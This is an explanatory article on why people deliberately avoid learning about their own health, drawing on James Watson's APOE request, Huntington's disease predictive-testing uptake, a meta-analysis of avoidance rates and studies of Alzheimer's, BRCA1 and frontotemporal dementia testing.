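# Deliberate avoidance of personal medical information

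## What does it mean to avoid medical information on purpose?

Medical information avoidance is the deliberate choice not to learn something about one's own health, or not to learn it yet. Examples include turning down a genetic test and staying away from a doctor who might diagnose an illness. The behaviour matters to physicians because undiagnosed diseases go untreated and infectious ones may spread, and to economists because it conflicts with a basic result of decision theory.

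James Watson, who helped discover the structure of DNA, is a famous example. In 2007, the company 454 Life Sciences and Baylor College of Medicine sequenced his genome and released it to public databases. *James Watson's genome sequenced* (Check, 2007) reports that the scientists left out only one gene, which is linked to Alzheimer's disease. Watson, then 79, had asked not to know about it because the disease is incurable and had killed one of his grandmothers. One variant of the gene, APOE, is ApoE4, which raises the risk of late-onset Alzheimer's.

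Privacy played some part in this. According to MIT Technology Review's *James Watson's DNA Secrets Revealed or Not* (2007), Watson realised only after announcing the project that he might not want the world to know which disease genes he carried. But privacy does not fully explain his choice, because he did not want to see the result even in private. He told a genetics congress in 2011 that he had no objection to the sequencing "with the exception of not wanting to know ApoE4", according to PLOS Blogs' *Why I Don't Want to Know My Genome Sequence*. He was otherwise glad of what he learned. His genome showed that he broke down beta blockers slowly, which explained why the ones he took for an irregular heartbeat had put him to sleep, and he changed drugs.

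Deleting the APOE gene from James Watson's genome file did not make his status impossible to learn, because geneticists can often infer a missing stretch of DNA from the stretches on either side. Nyholt, Yu and Visscher (2008) warned in *On Jim Watson's APOE status* that genetic information is "hard to hide" for this reason. They did not analyse Watson's own genome, out of respect for his request. Watson could presumably have found someone willing to do it, so his ignorance depended on his continuing choice not to know.

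### The definition and its hard cases

The usual definition of information avoidance comes from a 2010 review by the psychologists Sweeny, Melnyk and Miller: "behavior designed to prevent or delay the acquisition of available but potentially unwanted information". *Prevalence and predictors of medical information avoidance* (Offer, Oglanova and colleagues, 2025), which statistically pools 92 studies and six survey datasets, adopts it word for word. The word "designed" excludes accidental avoidance. The information need only be "potentially" unwanted, so the person need not know that the news is bad, just as Watson did not know which variants of APOE he had.

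*Information Avoidance* (Golman, Hagmann and Loewenstein, 2017) sets out two conditions for deliberate avoidance. The person must know that the information exists, and must either have free access to it or be unwilling to accept it even if it were free.

A woman who leaves a hospital letter unopened because she suspects what it says is avoiding information. This is true even if she plans to open it after the holidays, because the definition includes delay. She is not avoiding information if the letter is unopened only because it slipped under a pile of bills. An observer therefore can't tell from the unopened letter alone whether she is avoiding it.

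Skipped appointments have the same ambiguity, with more possible explanations. A man who cancels because he expects a cancer diagnosis is avoiding information, while one who cancels because he dreads the needle is avoiding pain and might be happy to hear his results by phone.

Failing to collect an HIV test result looks like a clearer case of deliberate avoidance. Golman and colleagues cite a 2004 survey by Sullivan, Lansky and Drake of more than 2,200 people at high risk of infection. Of those who had taken a test, 18% did not return for the result, and 23% of that group said they stayed away because they were afraid to get it. That is about 4% of everyone tested. The true share could be higher, since fear is awkward to admit to an interviewer, but nothing in the survey supports putting it at 18%. Offer and colleagues count failure to return for a result as one of five subtypes of avoidance,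 so their prevalence estimates can include people who forgot or could not get time off work.

Avoidance is even harder to identify when a patient never asks a question, because there is no action to record. Foust and Taber (2023), in *Information Avoidance: Past Perspectives and Future Directions*, want researchers to distinguish avoiding information from merely not seeking it, and to consider intention when they do. A patient who leaves the clinic without asking how long she has to live is avoiding the information if she deliberately held the question back, but not if it didn't occur to her or she thought the doctor would raise it.

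Someone who has never heard of a test is not avoiding it, since people can hardly choose to pass over information they don't know exists. Someone who cannot afford the test is harder to classify. On Golman and colleagues' account, whether he is avoiding it depends on what he would do if it were free, and his actual behaviour doesn't show that. He may not know himself. Golman and colleagues point out that people could use the price to justify, to themselves as much as to others, a refusal that had other motives.

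### Kinds of avoidance

*Healthcare Information Avoidance in the Context of Caring for a Child* (Jaaniste, Mohammed and Cowan, 2025), a review about parents of seriously ill children, draws two distinctions that apply equally well to patients. The first is between active avoidance, which means doing something to escape the information, such as refusing an appointment or walking out of a conversation, and passive avoidance, which means leaving something undone. The review's example of passive avoidance is not asking a question. The second is between behavioural avoidance, in which a person physically keeps the information away, for example by leaving a letter sealed, and cognitive avoidance, in which a person could hear the information but does not pay attention to it. An example of cognitive avoidance is a patient who spends a consultation thinking about where he parked the car because he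 would rather not follow what the oncologist is telling him.

The word "active" can mislead here because Golman and colleagues use it differently from Jaaniste and colleagues. Golman and colleagues call any form of deliberate avoidance "active information avoidance," so they would count a patient who holds back a question on purpose as active, while Jaaniste and colleagues would call that patient passive.

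Avoidance can also be partial or short-lived, and the same person can avoid information on one subject while seeking it on another, as Jaaniste and colleagues note. A man who reads his entire genome except for one gene is doing both. Jaaniste and colleagues add that clinicians sometimes mistake avoidance for denial when the person is only trying to take in bad news at a pace they can bear.

Doubting a result after receiving it is different from avoiding it. A woman who reads that she has diabetes and decides the laboratory mixed up the samples has acquired the information, so her response falls outside Sweeny and colleagues' definition. Golman and colleagues use a broader definition that counts biased interpretation as avoidance, but a clinic would need to help her differently from someone who never opened the letter.

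Some researchers think the usual definition is judgemental. Hicks, McKenzie and colleagues (2024), in *Information avoidance*, a review from information science, object that the literature treats avoidance as a fault in the person and assumes that the avoided information is true and relevant. They would define avoidance as any practice that moderates a person's contact with information, whether by reducing its intensity, restricting control over it or excluding some of it. They are right to question the quality of the information, since medical information can be outdated or wrong, and a person loses very little by declining a worthless test. But their definition is so broad that it includes sensible ways of coping with too much news, and it would be of little use for deciding whether someone who did not take a particular test was avoiding the answer. A more helpful case is one in which nobody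 can seriously dispute the quality of the information.

### Huntington's disease

Huntington's disease comes close to that case, and much of the research on avoidance concerns it. It is an inherited brain disease that gradually damages movement, thinking and mental health. It affects about 1 person in 8,000 in the UK, according to *Huntington's disease* (Massey and McLauchlan, 2024), a guide for hospital doctors and general physicians.

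A fault in a single gene, huntingtin, causes Huntington's disease. Everyone has two copies of the gene, one from each parent, and each copy contains a stretch in which three letters of the genetic code, CAG, repeat. People without the disease usually have around 18 to 20 repeats, though the count can range from 6 to 35. A count of 36 or more in just one copy causes Huntington's. Since an affected parent passes on either the expanded copy or the normal one, each child has a 50% chance of inheriting the disease, whether or not their siblings inherited it.

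Symptoms of Huntington disease usually begin between the ages of 30 and 50, and life expectancy is 15 to 20 years from diagnosis, according to the NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Patient with a family history of Huntington disease*. Many people at risk have therefore watched a parent fall ill, and must decide about work and children before they could expect symptoms themselves.

In 1993, researchers identified the CAG expansion that causes Huntington's disease, and since then laboratories have been able to count the repeats directly in a blood sample. A predictive test shows whether a person without symptoms will, or is likely to, develop a disease, and few are as decisive as this one. The NHS programme describes Huntington's as fully penetrant, which means that people who inherit the expansion can expect to develop the disease if they live long enough. APOE is much weaker evidence, since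 people with the risky variant may never get Alzheimer's. Longer repeats are associated with earlier onset of Huntington's, and counts above 60 usually lead to onset before the age of 20, but the test cannot predict the year in which a healthy 25-year-old's symptoms will start.

When Massey and McLauchlan published their guide in April 2024, no treatment could prevent or slow the disease, though doctors could ease some of the symptoms. Massey and McLauchlan thought a drug that delays or slows the disease might arrive within five to ten years.

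In the UK, an adult at risk of Huntington's disease can ask for a predictive test through the NHS, usually after several consultations about what a bad result would mean and who would be there to help. An insurer may ask for the result from anyone who applies for more than £500,000 of cover.

Some people with the disease are unaware of their own symptoms, which can look like avoidance. Massey and McLauchlan warn that patients often lack this insight. When brain damage causes the unawareness, neurologists call it anosognosia, and it does not count as avoidance because it does not come from a wish not to know. Studies of predictive testing mostly do not have this problem, because the people deciding whether to be tested do not yet have symptoms.

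### Why free information should never hurt

In the standard economic account, information is valuable only because it leads to better decisions, which is called its instrumental value. Suppose a 30-year-old woman whose father has Huntington's can either work hard and save for a long retirement, or work less and travel while she is young. The invented numbers below measure how well her life goes under each plan, on her own scale.

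| What she does | If she has the expansion | If she does not | Average at 50% risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saves for retirement | 40 | 100 | 70 |
| Travels now | 80 | 70 | 75 |
| Takes the test, then chooses | 80 | 100 | 90 |

Without the test, her best choice is to travel, which gives her 75 on average. With it, she travels if she has the expansion and saves if she does not, and her average rises to 90. The test's instrumental value is therefore 15. If the money and trouble of taking it outweighed that benefit, she would be right to decline it, so a refusal is weak evidence about whether a person wants to know unless the test is free and easy to take.

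Now suppose that travelling were worth 110 to her without the expansion. She would travel whatever the result, and the test would be worth nothing to her. It would still do no harm. No choice of numbers can push its value below zero, because a woman who has seen the result can always do exactly what she would have done without it. In symbols, where p(s) is the probability that state s is the true one and u(a, s) is how well action a turns out in that state:

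Σ p(s) · max u(a, s) ≥ max Σ p(s) · u(a, s)

The left side is her average when she learns the state before choosing the best action, and the right side is the highest average she can get by choosing one action in advance. The principle holds however accurate the test is. With the numbers in the table, if the test were right only 80% of the time, she would still follow the result, her average would be 83, and the test would be worth 8.

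The standard account implies that nobody should go out of their way to avoid valid information, because they can ignore it without being worse off. Golman and colleagues allow one exception within this account, for situations in which ignorance gives a strategic advantage. For example, if an insurer has the right to ask about a patient's test result, it can act on what she has learned even if she ignores it herself.

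Watson's request does not fit this theory. His APOE result may have had almost no instrumental value to a man of 79 with no treatment in prospect, in which case the theory predicts that he would not care whether he learned it, but he had it deleted. Huntington's disease is a harder case for the theory, since the result has obvious uses even without a cure. It can help people decide how long to work and how much to save, and couples who know that one of them carries the expansion can have embryos tested before a pregnancy begins. Yet Massey and McLauchlan report that fewer than one in five people at risk ask for the test. The theory may be wrong to assume that a person can ignore what she has been told. She can stick to her old plans after a bad result, but she cannot go back to not knowing, and the arithmetic above leaves out the distress of expecting the disease for ten or twenty years.

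## How many people at risk of Huntington's disease decline the test, and why?

Karen Anderson, who teaches psychiatry and neurology at Georgetown University, estimates that only 10 to 15% of people who know they are at risk of Huntington's disease have taken the direct gene test, a share that has barely changed. When laboratories began offering the test in 1993, she and her colleagues thought many people at risk would take it simply to end the uncertainty, she recalls in Georgetown University Medical Center's *Why Adults at Risk for Huntington's Disease Choose Not to Learn* (2019).

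People at risk also misjudge whether they will go through with the test. At one German centre, 71% of those who came for counselling between 1993 and 2004 initially wanted the test, but the share who went on to ask for a result fell from 67% to 38% over those years. These people were probably keener on testing than most people at risk, since they had made an appointment.

### The UK count

The largest study of uptake is *22 years of predictive testing for Huntington's disease* (Baig, Strong and colleagues, 2016). All 23 UK centres that offer predictive testing sent anonymous records of their tests to a shared database. Baig and colleagues estimate that 17.4% of people at 50% risk took the test between 1994 and 2014.

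The centres recorded 9,407 tests between 1993 and 2014, of which 8,441 were for people at 50% risk. Another 642 were for people at 25% risk, typically a patient's grandchildren, and are not counted in the uptake figure. Baig and colleagues left out people under 18 and all tests from 1993, when the direct test was available for only part of the year. After adding estimates for the roughly 5% of yearly centre reports that were missing, they had about 8,400 tests.

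Counting the people who could have taken the test was much harder, because no UK register lists everyone at risk. Baig and colleagues used a method devised by researchers in Victoria, Australia. Their calculation, simplified, starts from a rate of 12.3 patients per 100,000 adults. The UK had about 45 million adults in the mid-1990s, so roughly 5,500 had the disease. The Australian researchers had found 4.2 people at 50% risk for every person with symptoms, which means about 23,000 people in the UK were at 50% risk at the start.

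The number of people who have been at risk grows over time, because as patients die, others are diagnosed, and the children of the newly diagnosed learn that they are at risk. If the disease lasts 18.8 years on average, the whole patient population turns over slightly more than once in 21 years, which adds roughly 26,000 people to the initial 23,000. With 8,400 tests among these 49,000 or so people, uptake is about 17%. Baig and colleagues used population figures for each year and got 17.4%. Counting only the initial 23,000 would have given 36%.

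The published margin of error, 16.9% to 18.0%, understates the uncertainty because it covers only chance variation in the number of tests. The number of people with Huntington's is a larger source of uncertainty. Baig and colleagues recalculated uptake using a prevalence of 8 to 13 per 100,000 adults and either 4.2 or 5 people at risk per patient, and got results from 13.7% to 26.8%. Another study, which used GP records, had found a prevalence of only 5.96 per 100,000, but among people of all ages. Converting that figure to adults alone would put uptake at about 28%, which still means roughly seven in ten people at 50% risk had not taken the test.

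Not all of the untested people had declined the test. Some did not know that a relative had the disease. Others developed symptoms first and had a diagnostic test instead. Many were young. The median age at testing was 37, so a woman who turned 18 in 2013 counts as untested even if she takes the test in her thirties. Since 17.4% took the test, the share of people who were avoiding the result must be below about 83%.

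### Other countries

Baig and colleagues also collected uptake figures from elsewhere, ranging from 5% to 44.7%. Most of that spread probably comes from differences in how researchers counted the people at risk.

| Place | Years | Tests | Reported uptake | How researchers counted people at risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK | 1994–2014 | about 8,400 | 17.4% | Estimated, with newcomers added |
| Victoria, Australia | 1996–2003 | 333 | 15.4% | Estimated, with newcomers added |
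| Northern Ireland | 1990–2009 | 212 | 12.3–14.6% | Estimated, with newcomers added |
| Canada | 1987–2000 | 1,061 | 18% | Estimated, without newcomers |
| Greece | 1995–2008 | 256 | 8.6% | Estimated, without newcomers |
| France | 1993–1999 | 409 | 5% | Estimated, without newcomers |
| Netherlands | 1987–1997 | 752 | 24% | People on a register |
| Slovenia | 1997–2007 | 68 | 44.7% | People found in registers and medical records |

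Slovenia's figure is high partly because the denominator leaves out families the researchers never found. It also includes tests on people at less than 50% risk. Only the three places that used the Australian method can fairly be compared, and their figures all fall between 12% and 18%.

Recent reviews still rely on the 2016 figure. Massey and McLauchlan took their "fewer than one in five" from it, and *Genetic testing for Huntington's disease* (Hensman Moss, Ireland and colleagues, 2025) used it to estimate that more than 75% go untested. The 2025 review also gives a UK rate of about 20 predictive tests per million people a year. That would be around 1,300 tests a year, three times the average of about 430 that the centres recorded. The review cites Baig and colleagues for this rate, so the difference looks more like an error than a rise in demand.

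Demand in the UK was strongest at the beginning. The centres tested an average of 535 people at 50% risk each year from 1994 to 1998, and 362 a year from 1999 to 2014. The early figure presumably includes people who had been waiting for an accurate test.

### Leaving before the result

Some people start the testing process but withdraw before getting a result. At a clinic in Lyon, the share who did so rose from 9% to 21% between 1994 and 2017. The clinic saw 567 people in that time, and 448 of their files were complete enough to use.

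Withdrawal from the testing process is better evidence of reluctance than low uptake is, because someone who withdraws knows that the test exists and that she is at risk, and has reached the clinic at least once. She may still have left because the appointments took too long. A growing share of withdrawals could mean that the process had become more tiresome, or that counsellors had become better at helping people realise that they did not want to know.

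Some people who go through with testing have already guessed their result. Of 22 people in Lyon who asked for the test because they thought they had symptoms, 20 carried the expansion. Baig and colleagues suspect that some people with neurological signs also went through predictive testing in the UK. Uptake among people who feel well is therefore probably a little lower than the reported figure.

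### The reasons people give

Most research on motives concerns those who take the test. UK centres recorded the reasons for testing given by 4,743 people, who could give more than one. The most common was reducing uncertainty, at 70.5%, followed by planning for the future, at 57.7%. Only 9.6% mentioned hope of future treatments.

The one large study of why people decline comes from the Prospective Huntington At-Risk Observational Study, or PHAROS. Between 1999 and 2004 it enrolled 1,001 at-risk adults who had no symptoms, had not taken the test and did not plan to. They agreed to let the researchers analyse their huntingtin gene without telling them the result.

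Anderson and her colleagues analysed the reasons 733 of these people gave. According to Georgetown University Medical Center, the two main reasons were that no effective cure or treatment existed and that they could not undo the knowledge once they had it.

Under the standard economic account, the lack of a cure explains why people would be indifferent to the test, but not why they would refuse it. They might refuse because they can't unlearn the result if they regret knowing it. A participant might have both reasons, and think that without a treatment, nothing would make up for the risk of regret.

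Many of the PHAROS participants were also optimistic that within ten years there would be a treatment that eased symptoms or postponed the disease, though they were less sure about prevention. Their data came from 1999 to 2008, and in 2024 doctors still had no treatment that delayed the disease.

Some of them later changed their minds. In *Factors related to genetic testing in adults at risk for Huntington disease*, another analysis of the same group, 104 of the 1,001 took the test outside the study. So a stated plan not to test is a good but imperfect guide to what people will do. The enthusiasm of the German centre's clients was also an imperfect guide.

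PHAROS participants volunteered for repeated neurological examinations, so they were an unusual group. People who avoid anything to do with the disease would be unlikely to join such a study, and their reasons for declining the test may differ. However, *Psychosocial Impact of Huntington's Disease and Incentives to Improve Care*, a survey in an underserved region of Slovakia, found similar attitudes. At-risk respondents were determined not to take the test. They feared learning something they could not unlearn, and they worried about stigma.

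### Reasons that are not avoidance

Stigma is harder to classify, because it concerns what other people might learn. A man who would read his result in secret, but declines the test because he fears his employer will find out, is protecting his privacy. Worries about insurance are similar, but they can explain only a small part of the low uptake in the UK, where most people never apply for enough cover to have to disclose a result. Baig and colleagues also found a few people who took the test for insurance or mortgage purposes.

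The testing process puts other people off. Baig and colleagues list travel, missed work, time away from family, inflexible procedures and difficulty getting support as possible barriers, drawing partly on research in British Columbia, where a clinic may be very far away. They think distance matters less in the UK, which has 23 centres.

The time that counselling takes might discourage a person who has already thought the decision through and wants only the blood test, though a counsellor could reply that a few weeks' delay matters little when the result lasts a lifetime. More appointments do not guarantee good support. Hensman Moss and colleagues include an account by a graduate who had two consultations, tested positive and felt abandoned afterwards. Three months later, at a conference, the graduate learned that the clinic had given wrong information about repeat length and the start of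 symptoms.

Some people who decline the test are only postponing it. Another contributor to the same review, a man of 39, learned that his grandmother had had Huntington's. Because the disease was incurable, he decided not to take the test until he and his partner wanted children. When they did, he took it and found that he had 40 repeats. The couple are now pursuing IVF with genetic testing of the embryos.

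It is hard to say whether he was avoiding the information during those years. The usual definition of avoidance includes delay, and he had reason to think the news might be bad. But under the standard economic account, he did almost exactly what he should have done, which was to wait until the test could change a decision. An uptake study that closed a year earlier would have counted him among the people who never want to know.

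### Why a meta-analysis puts avoidance at 40%

In one population, more than 80% of people at 50% risk of Huntington's disease have not taken the test. Offer and colleagues estimate from their pooled studies that 40% of people avoid information about the disease, according to the news site Healthcare in Europe. The figures probably differ because they measure different things in different people.

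Offer and colleagues' estimates of avoidance include people who refused tests or put off appointments, but also people who ignored educational material or were only likely to avoid information. A woman who tells a researcher that she would want to know therefore counts as not avoiding information, even if she never books an appointment. In the German centre's records, many such people never got as far as a result.

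Who is sampled probably matters even more, because people who attend a genetics clinic or answer a questionnaire about testing are already willing to discuss the disease. Between 9% and 21% of people who started the process in Lyon withdrew, between 33% and 62% of people who came for counselling in Germany did not ask for a result, and about 83% of all people at 50% risk in the UK had not taken the test. The share without a result is larger in samples further removed from the clinic, so 40% is an unsurprising average for studies that recruit somewhere between the clinic and the whole at-risk population.

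Neither figure gives the share of people at risk who deliberately avoid the result. The 40% leaves out many of the most determined avoiders, who are hard to recruit, while the 83% includes people who don't know that they are at risk or have not yet decided.

### Carriers who do not want a date

People who take the test still have choices about what to know. Many carriers want to know when their symptoms will start, but current tests give only a rough estimate. Hensman Moss and colleagues report that the number of CAG repeats explains 50 to 70% of the variation in age at onset. Between 40 and 50 repeats, each additional repeat lowers the expected age at onset by about three years, but people with the same number of repeats can fall ill decades apart.

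The test leaves a few people uncertain about whether they will develop the disease. Those with 36 to 39 repeats may never have symptoms. About half of those with 39 repeats develop symptoms by the age of 70, compared with 30% of those with 38. In the UK, 4.5% of people at 50% risk who took the test between 2010 and 2014 had a result in the 36 to 39 range.

Laboratories also make mistakes in counting repeats. When a European project measured 1,326 samples again, its counts differed from the local laboratory's in 51% of cases, and in 13.3% the difference was larger than guidelines accept. In 47 cases, the new count changed whether the person "may" or "will" develop the disease. Most of the errors would change only the predicted age of onset, which is a good reason to be wary of those predictions.

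Researchers are trying to better predict when the disease will start and how fast it will progress. *Exploring mutation carriers' preferences regarding onset and progression of disease predictions* (Rensink, Schermer and colleagues, 2025) asked Dutch carriers whether they would want such predictions. The researchers interviewed 25 people without symptoms, 14 of whom carried the Huntington's expansion, while the rest carried the genes for two similar brain diseases. Almost all the Huntington's carriers liked the idea of a more precise prediction of onset. Younger carriers thought it would help them decide about careers and children, and some older ones wanted to plan retirement or the end of their lives. They were more hesitant about predictions of progression, which only a small majority of the whole group considered relevant.

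Two of the 14 Huntington's carriers would refuse every such prediction, as would two carriers of one of the other diseases, for various reasons. One participant said that knowing more about the future "hinders me from living in the present", and that it was sometimes nice to bury one's head in the sand.

Fourteen people are far too few to estimate how common this is. But everyone in the study had already chosen to take a predictive test, so they should have been unusually willing to hear bad news, and some carriers still did not want to be given a date. James Watson similarly did not want to know about one of his genes.

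### If a treatment arrives

The lack of a treatment is the one reason for declining the test that regulators could soon weaken, by approving a gene therapy called AMT-130. The biotechnology company uniQure developed the therapy, which lowers production of the huntingtin protein. Surgeons inject it into the brain in an operation lasting more than 12 hours, according to the Huntington's Disease Association's *A glimmer of hope in the treatment of Huntington's disease*. The charity warns that it is not a cure and may not suit everyone.

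On 2 November 2026, uniQure announced that the FDA, the US drug regulator, had accepted its application for AMT-130, a gene therapy for Huntington's disease. The FDA aims to decide by 1 May 2027, according to *FDA sets May 2027 decision date on AMT-130 gene therapy for HD* on HDBuzz, a news site where scientists write for families with Huntington's. HDBuzz points out that acceptance only starts the review and does not mean the FDA thinks the drug works. uniQure has also applied in the UK.

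The evidence comes from a small trial in people who already had early-stage Huntington's. In September 2025, uniQure reported on 12 patients who had received the high dose three years earlier. The Medicine Maker's *UCL and uniQure present new data for Huntington's disease gene therapy* reports that their disease had progressed about 75% less than in similar untreated patients, on a scale that combines movement, thinking and daily function. Edward Wild, a neurologist at the London hospital group UCLH, spoke of "truly stunning effectiveness".

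The four-year results were less striking. HDBuzz's *AMT-130 at Four Years* (September 2026) reports an estimated 44% slowing, again among 12 high-dose patients, but the difference was not statistically significant. With so few patients, the true effect could be much larger or smaller, or there could be none.

The comparison group is a further weakness. Some patients in the trial had a sham operation without the drug, but many of them became eligible for the real treatment after a year, so the long-term results depend on a comparison with patients from a separate observational study. The researchers matched the two groups on measured characteristics, but patients who volunteer for experimental brain surgery might still differ in ways that nobody recorded, such as how much help they have at home. uniQure is preparing a trial of about 200 people, a third of whom will receive standard care. It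 will follow them for three years, so full results cannot come before late 2029.

Even if the FDA approves AMT-130, most people at risk would not have an immediate reason to take a predictive test, because the trial treated people with symptoms, who can take a diagnostic test. People at risk would have a much stronger reason if doctors could treat carriers before they fell ill. They may face the choice sooner because of trials for people without symptoms, which generally require a known test result. Anderson worries that such trials could lead people who have refused testing for years to take a test that is not in their interest.

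Manufacturing Chemist's *Huntington's breakthrough* (2025) reported hopes that the three-year results would persuade more people at risk to take the test. No clinic appears to have reported a change in demand since then. If an effective treatment arrives, people who avoided the test only because nothing could be done should start to take it. A treatable disease is also less frightening to learn about, so a rise in testing would not prove that everyone who came forward had been waiting for a treatment.

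## How common is avoidance for other diseases?

Huntington's disease is rare and its test is unusually decisive, so people may behave differently when the disease is common or the result is less certain. Offer and colleagues also estimated how often people avoid information about diabetes, cancer, HIV and Alzheimer's. Their data cover 564,497 people in 25 countries, from studies dated 1987 to 2024.

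| Disease | Estimated share avoiding information | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 24.3% | 12.8–35.7% |
| Cancer | 29.1% | 23.3–34.8% |
| HIV | 31.7% | 24.6–38.9% |
| Huntington's | 40.4% | 26.0–54.8% |
| Alzheimer's | 41.3% | 1.8–80.7% |
| All studies together | 30.3% | 26.5–34.1% |

The confidence interval shows how far the true average could plausibly lie from the estimate. The last row also includes studies of other conditions.

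### What the 30% combines

Offer and colleagues searched three research databases in March 2024 and kept 85 reports containing 92 studies. They added six rounds of a national survey of Americans about cancer and health. From these sources, they drew 84 estimates of how common avoidance is.

The estimates cover five behaviours: avoiding information in general, being likely to avoid it, staying away from doctors, refusing a test, and failing to return for a result. A student who writes on a questionnaire that she would rather not know her cancer risk therefore counts the same as a man who never returns for his HIV result. Questionnaires probably underestimate avoidance, while missed appointments overestimate it, and it isn't clear which error is larger.

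About 46% of the samples came from the general public, 26% from people at high risk, 17% from patients and 9% from students. Just over half of the studies took place in the United States, and 82% did not choose their participants at random. One American HIV study had 366,280 participants, about 65% of the total, while a Huntington's study had 29.

That HIV study did not decide the result, because Offer and colleagues used a random-effects model, which assumes that the true rate differs from study to study. The model gives each study a weight of

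1 / (v + τ²)

where v is the variance due to the study's own sampling error and τ² is the variance of the true rates between studies. A huge study has a v close to zero, but τ² is the same for every study. The interval for the pooled figure is about 4 points either side of 30%, which, with around 80 estimates, implies that τ is roughly 17 percentage points. At that value, the study of 29 people gets about 80% as much weight as the study of 366,280. The 30% is therefore close to a plain average of the rates in about 80 studies, and the huge number of participants adds little to its precision.

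If true rates have an average of 30% and a standard deviation of 17 points, the rate in any particular group could be anywhere from almost zero to about 65%. The interval of 26.5% to 34.1% describes only the average, so a clinic that expected 30% of its own patients to avoid their results could be far off.

The researchers' institute announced the study under the headline *One in three people avoid information about their own health* (Max Planck Institute for Human Development). This goes further than the data, because the studies asked different people about different diseases and so can't show whether a third of people avoid medical information generally or most people avoid some of it. But Offer and colleagues can fairly reject the idea that avoidance is an anomaly, since it was common in many kinds of study.

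### Why the Alzheimer's estimate runs from 2% to 81%

The Alzheimer's figure comes from three studies of 34, 50 and 167 people, drawn from clinical, student and high-risk groups. The small samples explain little of the interval's width. If all 251 people had come from one population in which 41% avoided information, the interval would have run only from about 35% to 47%.

The published interval is wide mostly because the studies' results differ. Its width suggests that the true rates vary by about 35 percentage points around their average, which is roughly the spread of hypothetical rates of 10%, 35% and 80%. We can learn little about any particular person from the average of three such groups, and the data don't rule out that people avoid information about Alzheimer's less than about any other disease in the table.

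Other research confirms that avoidance rates for Alzheimer's depend heavily on who is asked. In *Amnestic MCI Patients' Perspectives toward Disclosure of Amyloid PET Results*, all 38 participants wanted the result of a brain scan for amyloid, a protein that builds up in Alzheimer's. They already had memory problems that the scan might help explain, and they could actually get their results. In *Interest in genetic susceptibility testing and disclosure of AD dementia risk*, people with normal cognition only stated a preference about learning their genetic risk of dementia, and 81% were interested, 13% were undecided and 6% were not interested.

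### People offered their own Alzheimer's risk

*Research Participant Interest in Learning Results of Biomarker Tests for Alzheimer Disease* (Goswami, Hartz and colleagues, 2025) describes what happened when researchers at Washington University in St Louis actually offered test results to older volunteers with normal cognition. They had followed the volunteers for years, collecting blood samples and brain scans, and had told them they would not receive the results.

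Between 2020 and 2024, the researchers wrote to 274 participants aged 65 or over who had no cognitive impairment. They offered each person their APOE status, which James Watson had declined to learn, and the results of a brain scan or an amyloid blood test. They also offered an estimate, based on these results, of the person's risk of developing the first signs of Alzheimer's dementia within five years. An enclosed brochure gave the arguments for and against knowing. In an earlier survey of the same cohort, 81% had said they were interested in their results. When offered them, 164 people (60%) accepted and 110 (40%) declined.

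This is unusually good evidence of avoidance because the results already existed, so nobody had to give blood or have a scan to get them, and the participants were evidently comfortable with medical research. But Goswami and colleagues counted people as declining if they did not respond to the letter and two telephone messages. When the team later called the 110 decliners to request interviews, 49 did not answer. If none of those 49 had ever considered the offer, the share who deliberately refused would be about 22%.

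Goswami and colleagues interviewed 26 of the decliners. The most common theme, raised by 21 people, was that knowing would be a burden. One woman thought that each time she forgot a name, she would wonder whether the disease had begun. Twenty said they might change their minds, including seven who would if a preventive treatment became available.

The gap between 81% and 60% could partly reflect what people had learned in between. *Disclosure of amyloid positron emission tomography results to individuals without dementia* describes a trial that randomly assigned 219 cognitively normal people to receive education about amyloid scans or a placebo. Education lowered their interest in seeing their results. People who say yes in a survey may therefore expect a clearer or more useful answer than the test can give. But the earlier St Louis survey also included some education, and interest remained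 high, so the prospect of receiving the result probably mattered too.

Blood tests should make this choice much more common, since they are easier to take than scans. In a 2026 survey by Northwestern University, most people said they would take a blood test for Alzheimer's (HealthDay, *Most people would take a blood test for Alzheimer's, study says*, 2026). The main barriers were cost (49%) and doubts about reliability (35%), and only 22% mentioned fear of a positive result. In St Louis, where the researchers already had the results, 53% of those offered a blood result declined, compared with 34% of those offered scan results. The gap shrank after Goswami and colleagues adjusted for age, race and family history, and could be due to chance.

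### Families offered BRCA1 results

Harmful variants of the BRCA1 gene greatly raise the risk of breast and ovarian cancer. A woman who carries one can have her breasts or ovaries removed before cancer develops, so a BRCA1 test result is more useful than an Alzheimer's risk score.

In a 1996 study, researchers approached 279 adults from families with a BRCA1 variant and offered them their test results after a session of education and counselling. Of the 192 who completed the first interview, 40% did not ask for their result. If those who did not complete the interview are also counted as declining, the figure is 57%.

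Many people who didn't ask for their result may have had reasons other than not wanting to know. People with health insurance had almost four times the odds of asking, perhaps because insurance could pay for the surgery or check-ups that might follow. People who knew more about the test were also more likely to ask. A month later, among carriers who had had neither cancer nor preventive surgery, two of 12 women intended to have their breasts removed and four of 12 their ovaries. The study did not follow the women long enough to show how many had the surgery.

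A different research programme offered education about hereditary cancer to 14 families with 2,549 blood relatives, and 388 of the relatives (about 15%) took a DNA test. This doesn't show that the other 85% avoided their results, because the 2,549 probably include children and people who never heard of the programme.

People also overstate their interest in cancer tests. In a study of smokers related to lung cancer patients, Goswami and colleagues found that 63% said they wanted a genetic test result for the disease, but only 38% chose to learn it. The table compares these figures with similar ones for three brain diseases.

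| Information | Said they wanted it | Chose to get it |
|---|---|---|
| Genetic risk of lung cancer | 63% | 38% |
| Alzheimer's risk, St Louis volunteers | 81% | 60% |
| Frontotemporal dementia gene, Netherlands | up to 68% | 7–17% |
| Huntington's gene | about 70% | 17% |

The gap is smaller for Alzheimer's than for Huntington's or frontotemporal dementia. That may be because the St Louis researchers already held the results and contacted people themselves, whereas people at risk of an inherited brain disease usually have to approach a clinic and attend several appointments.

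### Frontotemporal dementia

Frontotemporal dementia changes a person's behaviour, language or movement, often before 65, and no treatment slows it. A fault in one of three genes causes 20 to 30% of cases. As with Huntington's, each child of a carrier has a 50% chance of inheriting the fault.

*Reasons for and against presymptomatic genetic testing in frontotemporal dementia* (Graafland, Seelaar and colleagues, 2026) is the source of the Dutch figures in the table, and it adds that demand may have grown recently. Part of the early reluctance came from relatives. In *A Decade of Genetic Counseling in Frontotemporal Dementia Affected Families*, Riedijk, Niermeijer and colleagues (2009) found that people who came to their Rotterdam clinic reported substantial family opposition to testing. Some people who avoided testing because relatives objected may have wanted to know their result.

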